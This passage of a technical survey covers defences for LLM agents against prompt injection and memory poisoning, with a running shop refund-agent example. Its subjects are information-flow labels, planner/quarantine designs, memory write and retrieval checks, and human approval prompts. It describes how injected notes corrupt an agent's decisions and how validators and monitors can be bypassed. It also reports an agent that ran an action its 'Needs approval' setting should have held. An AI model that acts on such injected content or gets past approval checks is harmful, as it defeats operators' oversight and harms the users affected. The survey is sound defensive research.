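FIDES keeps the agent's usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time, but hides untrusted results from the model. When a tool returns data that would make the history untrusted, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness replaces it with the stored data. Because the history stays trusted, the model can still choose the recipient of an email whose text comes from an untrusted document.

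If the planning model needs information from a variable, it can query a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable with the same label. FIDES can also restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list. For example, the query might be whether an email contains a meeting request. A single "yes" can hardly carry an injected instruction, so the policy may let the planning model see it. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the AgentDojo tests because most tasks did not need them, so the success rates don't measure how well restricted answers work.

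The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent (50.0% against 41.9%) when both run under label checks. FIDES's completion rate is still 34 points below that of the unprotected agent. About 24 of those points are due to the variables and the quarantined model, since FIDES completed only 60.6% of tasks with its checks switched off. The checks account for the other 10 or so.

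Most of the loss therefore came from the changed harness, not the restrictions. GPT-4o confused variable names and did not use the quarantined model consistently. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the gap between FIDES without checks and the ordinary agent shrank from 24 points to 6. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that better models will close much of the gap. Training a model to work with variables might also help, but nobody did so in these tests.

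The guarantee has limits even if every label is right. A malicious email can still cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the correct person. FIDES controls the data that tools send, but it doesn't control what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. If the refund agent emailed only customers who had failed a fraud check, receiving an email would reveal that the customer had failed, regardless of its text.

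### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text, and the interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

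For the refund agent, the program could look like this:

```
order  = read_order(session.order)
reason = ask_quarantined(message, "damaged, late or other?")
if reason == "damaged":
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
    send_email(order.account_email, "We have refunded your order.")
```

The customer can influence whether the refund runs by lying about the damage, but no text in the message can add a line to the program or replace `order.account_email`.

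Without labels on the data, separating the two models can still let private information leak. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a quarantined model drafts a reply from private notes and a public email. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes, and the plan sends the reply as written. With labels, the reply counts as private because one of its inputs was private, so a check can block it from being sent.

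CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request, but the refund agent's user is a customer whom the shop does not trust. The planner would have to work from the shop's standing instructions and treat the customer's message as data. Its program would then be almost the same for every customer, so the shop could write it by hand.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested CaMeL with five models on the 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks in AgentDojo. The totals without CaMeL combine the paper's results for the three environments.

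| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 24.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 50.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 29.8 |

CaMeL gave the strongest protection of the ten defences tested against attacks that rewrite the injected text after each failure. With GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against CaMeL. With the other models, they succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases.

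The benefit depends on the model. Without a defence, attacks on Claude-Haiku-4.5 succeeded at most 3.8% of the time in any environment, so an operator would give up 30 points of task success to remove a small measured risk. That may still be worthwhile for an agent that moves large sums, because the benchmark covers only some attacks and CaMeL's checks do not depend on how an injection is worded.

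These success rates are lower than CaMeL's reputation suggests. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo as still high. Ma and colleagues used smaller, cheaper models and left out the office tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The results with o1 suggest that such designs depend heavily on the choice of model.

### Wrapping an agent or rebuilding it

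Information-flow control can either wrap an existing agent or require the operator to rebuild it. A control wraps an agent if the operator can add it around the existing planning loop without changing the model's instructions, tools or results. If the control changes how the model plans, the operator is rebuilding the agent, even if the tools stay the same.

| Approach | What the operator adds | Effect on the planning loop |
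|---|---|---|
| Origin checks on arguments | Rules about which sources may supply which arguments | None until a refusal |
| One label for the whole history | Labels on tool results and a check before each call | None until a refusal |
| Sandboxes inside tools | Edited tool code and a policy engine | None until a refusal |
| FIDES | Labels, variables, a quarantined model and new instructions | The model sees names in place of untrusted results |
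| CaMeL | Labels, an interpreter, a quarantined model and policy functions | A program written in advance replaces the loop |

Origin checks look like the best starting point for a retrofit. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks where sensitive arguments come from, and VIGIL, which follows values across the tool calls it observes. The refund agent's harness could record the addresses that `read_order` returned for this customer and refuse any other recipient. Such checks work for exact values such as addresses and account numbers, but not for a secret the model has paraphrased.

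ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it lowered task success by at most 7 points with three of the models, by about 11 points with GPT-5.4-mini, and by about 16 points with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. ROPE was less strict than CaMeL, and 4.4% of the adaptive attacks against it succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so the comparison is not independent.

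FIDES requires more changes to an agent than a wrapper does, but less than a rebuild. A developer who writes the harness can add it to an existing loop, but has to write new instructions that teach the model to use variables. Costa and colleagues tuned their instructions by hand on the office tasks.

Adopting CaMeL means rebuilding the agent, although an operator can keep the existing tools and tests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) demonstrates this reuse with a different interpreter for agent programs. A thin translation layer passes each AgentDojo task and the tools to the interpreter and writes the results back, so the benchmark's tasks, attacks and scoring run unmodified. Developers can also start from public code. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) builds on existing implementations to extend CaMeL to systems of several cooperating agents.

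A rebuilt agent may still need work on its policies. Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that CaMeL and FIDES apply the same policy to every user. Prudentia, a later system built on FIDES, lets users override the default policy for a request.

### Labelling existing tools and data

Deployed tools rarely return labels, so the operator has to add them. Costa and colleagues wrote functions that wrap AgentDojo's tools and label the results, some of which work for many tools and others for only one. To label confidentiality, they treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although somebody may have shared the email more widely.

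They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. This gives a clear baseline for an experiment, but a real operator has to decide which fields to trust without a list of future attacks. For example, the refund agent's `run_sql` queries a database that the shop owns, but the delivery instructions column contains text written by customers. If the shop labels the whole database as trusted, an injection in that column passes as trusted data, but if it labels everything as untrusted, the agent can no longer use the account address. The shop has to label each column individually, including any added later.

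Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to "trusted" after a classifier finds no injection in it. This would block fewer tasks, but the protection would then depend on the classifier, and they warn against weakening the guarantee in this way.

The checks also take time, because each question to the quarantined model adds a turn and FIDES runs one tool call at a time. Its designers had not optimised either process, and propose combining several questions into one.

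### When the plan depends on untrusted content

An agent cannot plan some tasks without reading untrusted text. One AgentDojo user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file of notices from a landlord, and another asks it to do everything on an online to-do list. CaMeL's planner cannot write the program because it is never given the instructions. FIDES can show them to the model, but the history then becomes untrusted, so the checks block most banking operations.

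Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right sequence of tool calls depends on the data, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack. Li and colleagues count only 6 because they use a narrower criterion, whether the agent must change its plan partway through. They argue that AgentDojo therefore makes any defence that holds an agent to its first plan look better than it is.

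Li and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. They report severe losses of task success for CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on the same tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, success fell from 46.7% to 43.3% under ROPE and to 6.7% under Progent, which uses generated call rules. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, ROPE's loss was larger, from 36.7% to 25.0%. ROPE probably does better because an origin check leaves the agent free to change its plan. The two benchmarks share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

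The FIDES paper argues that most of the system's failures on AgentDojo are intended, because the policy exists to stop an agent from obeying a file of unknown origin and then moving money. It also predicts that planners would do better if they knew the labels and policies. For example, when a user asks for a password-reset link, such a planner could look only at emails from trusted senders.

The first reply is convincing for the landlord's notices but less so for the login page, where the instruction is harmless and necessary for the task. An operator can sometimes avoid the conflict by supplying the information through a trusted route. For example, if a customer has moved and wants the refund confirmation sent to a new email address, the label check will rightly block an address taken from the conversation. The agent can instead direct the customer to the account page. Once the shop has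 verified the change there, `read_order` returns the new address as trusted data.

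## Restricting what an agent remembers

Labels control where data goes during a task. An agent with a persistent memory can also carry text into later tasks, after the harness has discarded the original message. For example, a false note that the refund agent saves in March can still influence a refund in June.

### Four kinds of memory

Information from the past reaches the refund agent in four forms.

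| Kind of memory | On the refund agent | Lifetime | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | The instructions, messages and tool results that the harness sends with each model call | The session | Whoever writes the harness |
| Compacted summary | A shorter text that replaces the history of a long session | The rest of the session | Whoever writes the harness |
| Persistent memory | Customer notes, customer profiles and lessons from earlier cases | Until somebody deletes it | Whoever controls the store |
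| Knowledge in the weights | General knowledge about refunds and habits from training | Until somebody retrains or replaces the model | Whoever can train the model |

A developer with a rented model can therefore restrict all but the last. A business that subscribes to a hosted product depends on the vendor, which may withdraw persistent memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, excluded Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped long-term memory during the study.

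One kind of memory can turn into another. If the harness saves a compacted summary at the end of a session, the summary becomes persistent memory. If the shop fine-tunes a model on old conversations, their content can enter the weights, and deleting a note will not remove it from them.

Persistent memory is harder to control than an ordinary customer database because the model writes most of it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The memory software retrieves old memories related to the new messages and shows both to a language model, which writes new memories. The software retrieves these in later sessions, so the model writes memories from other memories. In one test on long conversations, the model produced 967 memories from 2,795 messages.

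### Rules on what the agent may store

A write rule is a check between the model and the store. The strictest version replaces free text with fixed fields:

```
allow write delivery_place  in {door, neighbour, locker}
allow write language        in {en, fr, de}
otherwise deny
```

These fields cannot hold an instruction, so the rule works whatever the model proposes. But the shop cannot store useful notes such as "hard of hearing, prefers email" until somebody adds a field for them.

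Common frameworks for building agents leave such rules to the developer. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK for six safeguards: a policy check between planning and action, limits on each session's tools, validation of memory writes, checks wherever data passes between parts of the agent, authenticated messages between agents, and runtime monitoring. None of the frameworks enabled any of these by default. Developers could configure at least a partial version of five in the OpenAI Agents SDK, four in LangChain and one in AutoGPT. All three lacked validation of memory writes, although the OpenAI Agents SDK had no memory layer of its own.

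Hossain and colleagues tested what the missing validation could lead to by building a LangChain agent that approved or denied simulated welfare claims and carried its conversation history from one claim to the next. A quarter of the way through a run of 40 claims, they added one false policy note to that history, telling the agent to deny certain applicants from one region. With the small Qwen2.5 3B model, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%, and the agent wrongly denied 88.9% of the region's eligible applicants. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, which made no mistakes without the note, got every targeted case wrong with it.

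The damage can be hard to notice from overall accuracy. Under a more complex policy with five conditions, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.0%, while wrongful denials in the region rose from 25% to 87.5%.

The researchers then wrapped two checks around LangChain, neither of which uses a language model. One was a policy gate on tool calls. It blocked all 100 forbidden calls in a separate test, every one of which had succeeded without it. But denying a claim is an ordinary action for this agent, so a gate does not catch wrongful denials. The other check, a memory validator, works as follows:

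1. If the text comes from outside the agent, the validator rejects it if it matches known patterns of attempts to override policy.
2. It also rejects outside text that is not valid JSON, a format for structured data.
3. It rejects text from any source that matches patterns for denying claims to a particular group.
4. It stores everything else and silently drops the rejected text.

With the validator, Qwen's accuracy recovered to 96.7%, and the note no longer changed any of its decisions. The check took about 0.016 milliseconds per write. For GPT-4o-mini under the complex policy, 16.7% of the targeted decisions still differed from the clean run. But wrongful denials returned to the original 25%, so the remaining differences may reflect ordinary variation in the model's answers.

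The validator stopped a note that matched its patterns, but Hossain and colleagues warn that a differently worded note could get past it. Their proof that the two checks together prevent lasting policy violations assumes that the validator rejects every harmful write. The procedure also depends on correct source labels. If the refund agent summarises a customer's message and the harness labels the summary as the agent's own, steps 1 and 2 don't apply. If the harness labels the summary as external, step 2 rejects every ordinary sentence, including "leave parcels with the neighbour". The researchers did not measure how many useful notes the validator would reject.

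*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another approach, a framework called SSGM that rejects updates to long-term memory if they violate properties specified in advance. For the shop, one property could be that no note affects whether a refund needs a photo of the damage.

### Separation, source labels and expiry

The memory store should return only the notes of the customer who is logged in, and the harness, not the model, should supply the customer number. This is a filter on a database query, so it is deterministic, and it is easy to add if every entry already has a customer number. The shop can also filter notes by task, so that a refund session does not load marketing notes.

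Shared lessons undermine this separation. The agent might generalize from a few cases, write "long-standing customers don't need to send a photo", and then apply that lesson to everyone. The shop can forbid shared lessons or have an employee approve each one. The same survey lists as an open problem how fine-grained access control should be when several agents share one memory.

Source labels extend information-flow control across sessions. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a signed record to every memory entry, showing its origin and which retrieved entries influenced it. An entry written under the influence of an untrusted one also counts as untrusted, so the harness can let the agent read it but not use it to justify a sensitive action. In the paper's tests, this stopped all attacks in three scenarios and added less than a millisecond per operation. The tests used a deterministic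 simulation to isolate the mechanism, so they don't show how well the system works with a live model. The guarantee also depends on estimates of influence between entries, because the untrusted label passes on only while the estimate stays above a threshold.

Expiry limits how long a false note can do harm, but only if summaries inherit the note's expiry date. Suppose notes expire after 90 days, and on day 89 the agent writes a summary that repeats a false note. If the summary gets its own 90 days, the false claim survives until day 179, and another summary can extend it again. A summary should therefore expire no later than its oldest source.

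### Checks when the agent retrieves a memory

Some false memories look harmless until the agent applies them to a particular request, so two systems check memories when the agent retrieves them. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of corrupted entries, often because the entries looked harmless in isolation.

A-MemGuard checks an agent's memories against each other. For each request, it retrieves several memories (four by default) and has the model reason from each one separately. It drops any memory whose reasoning departs from the majority and stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares the agent's plan with these lessons and makes the agent revise the plan if it resembles one. A-MemGuard does not change the agent's core architecture.

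The next table gives results for an agent that answers questions about health records. DPR and REALM are two methods of retrieving memories.

| Model and retrieval method | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, A-MemGuard | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
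| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

Wei and colleagues claim that their defence reduces attack success by over 95% with minimal loss of performance. On the health-records task, success at the retrieval stage did fall from 100% to about 2%, but complete attacks still succeeded in 6% to 36% of cases. The defence was weaker on a general question-answering task, where attack success fell only from 48.1% to 42.9% in one configuration. The loss of performance was not always minimal either, since accuracy on health records fell by about 10 and 12 points in two of the four configurations. Accuracy on question answering rose in three of the four.

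Voting over more memories helps. When Wei and colleagues retrieved eight memories instead of four for the Llama agent with DPR, the success rate of complete attacks fell from 36.2% to 4.3%, and accuracy rose slightly. But voting relies on most memories being sound. A customer of the refund agent may have only one note, in which case there is no majority. In *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted memories, an adapted version of A-MemGuard skips the vote when it receives a single record. In an old store, a false note and three summaries derived from it can outvote the correct entries.

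*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) assesses each "experience", a lesson that a model distils from earlier runs, before the agent receives it. It builds a graph that links the lesson to the current task and to the actions, results and files behind it. A trained predictor uses the graph to estimate the risk that the lesson helps an attack succeed and the risk that it makes the legitimate task fail. If the larger risk exceeds a threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson and the predictor assesses it again. ExpGuard withholds the lesson if repeated rewriting does not lower the risk enough.

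To train the predictor, the researchers ran the same task twice from the same saved state, once with the original lesson and once with a version whose instructions they had neutralised. They labelled the lesson an attack risk if an attack succeeded only with the original, and a task risk if the task succeeded only with the neutralised version.

The next table averages the results for three kinds of memory corruption.

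| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | A-MemGuard | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATE-Bench | Attack success | 53.6% | 18.2% | 12.6% |
| STATE-Bench | Task success | 33.6% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| AppWorld | Attack success | 51.4% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| AppWorld | Task success | 38.9% | 60.2% | 65.6% |
| MemoryArena | Attack success | 67.3% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| MemoryArena | Task success | 21.9% | 57.8% | 64.0% |

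ExpGuard did better than A-MemGuard in every case. It added an average of 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens to each task, while A-MemGuard added 13.2 seconds and about 2,500 tokens. Task success rose because the corrupted lessons had also been interfering with legitimate tasks. The comparison includes no agent with an uncorrupted memory, so it doesn't show what drawbacks ExpGuard has when nobody has tampered with the memory.

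ExpGuard's predictor misses many risky lessons. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless lessons, it found 69% to 76% of the risky ones. In a store of 1,000 lessons, 100 of them risky, that setting would catch about 72 risky lessons and flag 90 harmless ones. ExpGuard tries rewriting a flagged lesson before removing it, which limits the loss from false alarms. It also acts only when the agent explicitly retrieves a lesson, so a harness that inserts customer notes into every prompt would bypass it.

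Both systems are probabilistic. Adding ExpGuard to a deployed agent also requires records of where each lesson came from, without which it would lose part of its advantage. On MemForm, with GPT-6 Luna as the agent's model, ExpGuard scored 0.714 for ranking lessons by risk, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.137. A simpler classifier that read only the text of each lesson scored 0.607.

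### Notes older than the rule

A new write rule does not affect entries the agent stored before the rule existed. Suppose that on 1 June the shop bans instructions in notes, and the agent's memory contains the following entries about one customer.

| Date | Entry | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Note: "Trusted customer, no checks needed for refunds" | A conversation |
| 2 April | Profile: "Long-standing customer, refunds go through without a photo" | The March note and earlier orders |
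| 9 May | Shared lesson: "Skip the photo for long-standing customers" | This profile and two others |
| 3 June | Note: "Refunded £38 for a kettle, no photo requested" | The profile and a new conversation |

If the shop deletes the March note, the profile and the shared lesson remain. The June note satisfies the new rule because it records an event and contains no instruction. But the old profile influenced what the agent wrote in it, and the agent may later treat the note as a precedent.

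*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes the same failure for summaries, saved outputs and skills, which can stay visible after somebody removes or updates their source. Finding them requires a record of which entries each memory came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that a retrofitted store has no place to record which memories justified an action, so an auditor can only guess which memory caused the action.

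The shop can use dates as a rough substitute. Any profile, summary or note about this customer written from 4 March onward might derive from the March note, but earlier entries cannot. The search also has to cover every customer whose sessions retrieved the shared lesson. This method will flag many harmless entries, but it needs only timestamps and customer numbers.

Even a complete record of descendants may not be enough, because unrelated entries can jointly reveal what the deleted note said. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. For each secret, they marked the messages that state it and all minimal sets of other messages from which a reader could work it out. Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret, $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of those sets, and $X$ the messages that somebody deletes. The memory has forgotten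 the secret if

$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The deletion must remove every direct statement of a secret and break every indirect route to it. For any secret, at most five further deletions would have been enough.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. After they deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them, a model given the surviving evidence could still recover 85% to 99% of the secrets. When they let a language model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 search results, 39% to 76% remained recoverable. The assistant itself revealed far fewer secrets because its search often missed the surviving evidence, so asking an agent whether it remembers something is a poor test of deletion. In one design that stores only original messages, the assistant could produce 8% to 11%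 of the secrets after these extra deletions, while 41% to 46% remained recoverable.

Searching more widely helped more than deleting everything in the original search results. For the refund agent, this suggests looking up old entries by customer and order number as well as by similar wording. Zhang and colleagues studied private facts, not false permissions, but the refund agent could make a similar inference. Three records of refunds without a photo could lead it to conclude that the customer is exempt, even after the shop has deleted every note that states the exemption.

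### Deleting, quarantining or rebuilding

The shop has three ways to deal with the old entries.

| | Delete | Quarantine | Rebuild from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Remove the suspect entries and their descendants | Keep them, but exclude them from retrieval | Write a new store from old conversations under the new rule |
| Requirement | A way to find the descendants | A status field that every retrieval path respects | Complete logs and a reliable write rule |
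| Main risk | Missed descendants, or loss of useful notes | A path that ignores the status | The same false claim passes the new rule |
| Reversible | No, except from backups | Yes | Yes, while the old store exists |

**Deletion** suits entries that the shop has no right to keep. If each summary has a record of its sources, the software can find every summary that relied on a deleted entry. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a procedure that withdraws those summaries and rebuilds them from the surviving records. Without rebuilding, the shop would lose a whole summary because of one bad sentence, which *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) calls excessive deletion. If memory has several layers, the software has to rebuild them in order, since a lesson may depend on a profile that has not been rebuilt yet.

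Deleted text can also remain in the storage software's unused database pages, index files and backups. *Forget the Lineage*, which lists these locations, also reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory layer, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table. These copies matter for privacy, but they cannot influence the refund agent unless some retrieval path reads them.

**Quarantine** is faster, and the shop can reverse it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps outdated memories for auditing but excludes them from normal retrieval. The shop could quarantine every free-text note on 1 June without first deciding which ones are false. The agent would also lose access to the harmless notes until somebody reviewed them. Quarantine does not satisfy a customer's erasure request, because the data still exists.

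**Rebuilding** gives the cleanest result if the logs are good enough. The shop passes old conversations through the new write rule and stores only what it accepts. It should leave out the agent's own past decisions, because a log entry such as "refund paid, no photo" may result from the March note. The shop can fill many fields without using conversations, for example by copying delivery preferences from the account system, where the customer entered them. If a language model writes the new summaries, the shop has to test the agent again, because they may omit details that the old ones contained.

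These options also work in sequence. The shop can quarantine all free-text notes on the day the rule starts, then rebuild the fields the agent needs, and delete the old store once nobody needs it for an investigation. The shop also has to end open sessions, because their working context or compacted summaries may already contain the March note.

None of this guarantees that every trace of the exemption is gone. The shop can get a firmer guarantee by making `issue_refund` refuse any refund without a photo on file, so that the decision doesn't depend on the agent's memory. An overlooked note can then at most make the agent propose a refund that the tool will reject. The customer waits a little longer, but the shop loses no money.

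### How much an agent depends on its memory

Restricting memory can also reduce how much useful work an agent completes. The loss may be larger if the model was trained to rely on a particular form of memory. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that coding model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. A context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. OpenAI reports that the model worked on some internal test tasks for more than 24 hours.

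OpenAI ran all the published evaluations with compaction switched on, so the results don't show how the model performs without it or with a different kind of summary. If an operator starts removing customer details from the summaries, for example, a model trained on fuller ones may continue without looking the details up again.

A cruder way of shortening the history did little harm in experiments on coding agents. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-benchVerified. The control kept the full history and ended the run when the context window was full. The other began to shorten old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones. It left the task description and the model's replies intact.

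With a small window of 20,480 tokens, the average share of target tests that the agent fixed rose from 28% to 49%, and the number of fully solved tasks rose from 43 to 72. The gain cannot be credited to the shortened results alone, because the same configuration also warned the model when it repeated itself and corrected or blocked a few predictable command errors, and Lewis did not test these parts separately. The agent also took more model turns (6,517, compared with 3,280 for the control) because the control often ran out of space and stopped.

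With a window of 262,144 tokens, the advantage disappeared. The difference in the average share of fixed tests was −0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 3.9). This result is more useful for a retrofit because the shortened history caused no clear loss even when space was no longer scarce. However, the shortening reduced the prompt by only about 7% per turn. Lewis ran each task once per configuration and tested only open-weight models on coding.

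*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such comparisons. Across seven models, none of three production harnesses performed best on average, and switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same configuration. With Claude Opus 5, removing the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code changed the result on one set of hard tasks by at most one task. A strong model may therefore depend less on its harness than the small models whose performance dropped so much after a change of tools. However, these tests did not measure how the model would perform without persistent memory.

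ExpGuard comes closest to testing the removal of persistent memory. When Chen and colleagues set the risk threshold to zero, their system withheld every retrieved lesson. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11% to 13% of its tasks. It had completed 22% to 39% with corrupted lessons and no defence, so on these benchmarks even a partly corrupted memory was more useful than none. The result does not separate the value of the lessons from the effect of training, because the researchers did not train one model with memory and another without it.

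The refund agent probably depends on its notes much less, since `read_order` supplies most of what a refund requires. The shop can reduce this dependence further by moving useful facts from the notes into tool results. If `read_order` also returns the customer's preferred language and delivery place, the agent still has both when the shop closes the old note store.

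## Human approval and the writing of permission policies

Some decisions don't fit a rule that software can check. The shop can limit a refund to the price paid, but deciding whether a £180 coffee machine arrived broken takes judgement. For these decisions, an operator can add an approval step, in which the harness holds a proposed tool call until a person accepts or rejects it. Someone must also write a policy that determines which calls to hold.

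### Pausing a call

Suppose the shop requires an employee to confirm every refund above £50. The model proposes `issue_refund` for £180 as it did before the retrofit. The harness saves the call with its arguments and sends a request to an employee. If the employee accepts, the harness runs the saved call; otherwise, it returns a refusal to the model. As with a call check, the tool schema stays the same.

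The employee can judge only what the request shows, and `issue_refund(10518, 180)` shows very little. A better request would be: "Refund £180 to the card used for order 10518 (coffee machine, £180, delivered 2 May). The customer reports a cracked tank. No photo on file. We cannot recall the payment." *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) described every action to participants in this plain style, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and put the technical tool name behind an icon.

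The harness should take these facts from the call and the shop's records, because an injected instruction can influence a description that the model writes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that never sees the agent's own messages, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The same precaution makes sense for a human reviewer.

### Tasks that wait

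A long task may reach its first approval request when nobody is at work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that permission restrictions in Codex often made long background sessions impossible. A harness can let the agent continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the action awaiting approval, and treat the request as refused if nobody answers within a set time. For reversible actions, Yan suggests instead running the action after a short countdown unless the user cancels it.

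Circumstances can change while a request waits. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that becomes invalid because the recipient's contact details have changed or somebody has withdrawn the approval. Another employee may also refund the coffee machine by hand while the agent's request is still open. The harness should therefore give each request an expiry time and repeat the automatic checks just before it runs the call.

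A crash can also cause an agent to make a payment several times after a single approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat an approved action when they retry or resume a task. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because the resumed run gets a new token. The service that issues the tokens can prevent it by keeping a permanent count of how often each approval has led to an action. The approval should also be stored in a durable record outside the prompt, because compaction may drop or distort it if it exists only in the conversation history.

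### What the settings promise and what the agent does

In a July 2026 study, Michael and Roesner examined permission settings in 21 research systems and five commercial agents. For the commercial agents, they granted access to a test email account or a folder, tried each available setting, then revoked access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

| How users state permissions | Research systems | Commercial agents |
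|---|---|---|
| They can't; the system sets the rules | 5 | ChatGPT agent mode |
| In ordinary language | 6 | None |
| By choosing from fixed options, such as "always" or "never" | 5 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT chat mode |
| With security labels | 3 | None |
| With structured rules | 2 | None |
| With their own code | 1 | None |

One research system offers two of these forms, so it is counted twice. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules deterministically, but only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. None of the systems combines deterministic enforcement with formally defined rules and little work for the user.

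The commercial agents usually let users revise permissions, but some settings did not do what their names suggested. With Claude's email permission set to "Needs approval", the agent created a draft without asking. According to the browser's log, Claude had marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Users could prevent this only by disabling the tool.

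In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, reopened sessions kept their earlier permission to read or delete files, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode asked before every such action. Codex was more transparent, with an automatic reviewer that had a visible switch and was off by default, but users could not turn it on for only some tools.

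These products are closed and change quickly, so the findings describe a few weeks in mid-2026. An operator can still use the method by setting a tool to "ask", requesting the action and checking in the log whether anybody approved it.

### Approval rates and habituation

Claude Code users accept almost every permission prompt. Anthropic reported an early figure of 93%, and in August 2026 its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

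Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

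This decline is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than programmers on real projects, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them.

An approval step can stop a dangerous call only if the harness asks about it and the person refuses. If $s$ is the share of dangerous calls that trigger a request and $v$ the share of those that the person refuses, the step stops

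$$s \times v$$

of all dangerous calls. Asking about every call gives $s = 1$, but with the testers' late refusal rate the step would stop only 5%. A policy that asks rarely and picks out half of the dangerous calls would stop $0.5 \times 0.17$, or 8.5%, if people kept their early refusal rate. The selective policy does better with far fewer interruptions, though both results are poor.

Frequent prompts also lead users to switch them off. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with `python`. Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection that prompts provide.

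### Automatic reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added a second model that decides most requests in place of the user. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. It changes only the reviewer and keeps the sandbox's file and network limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

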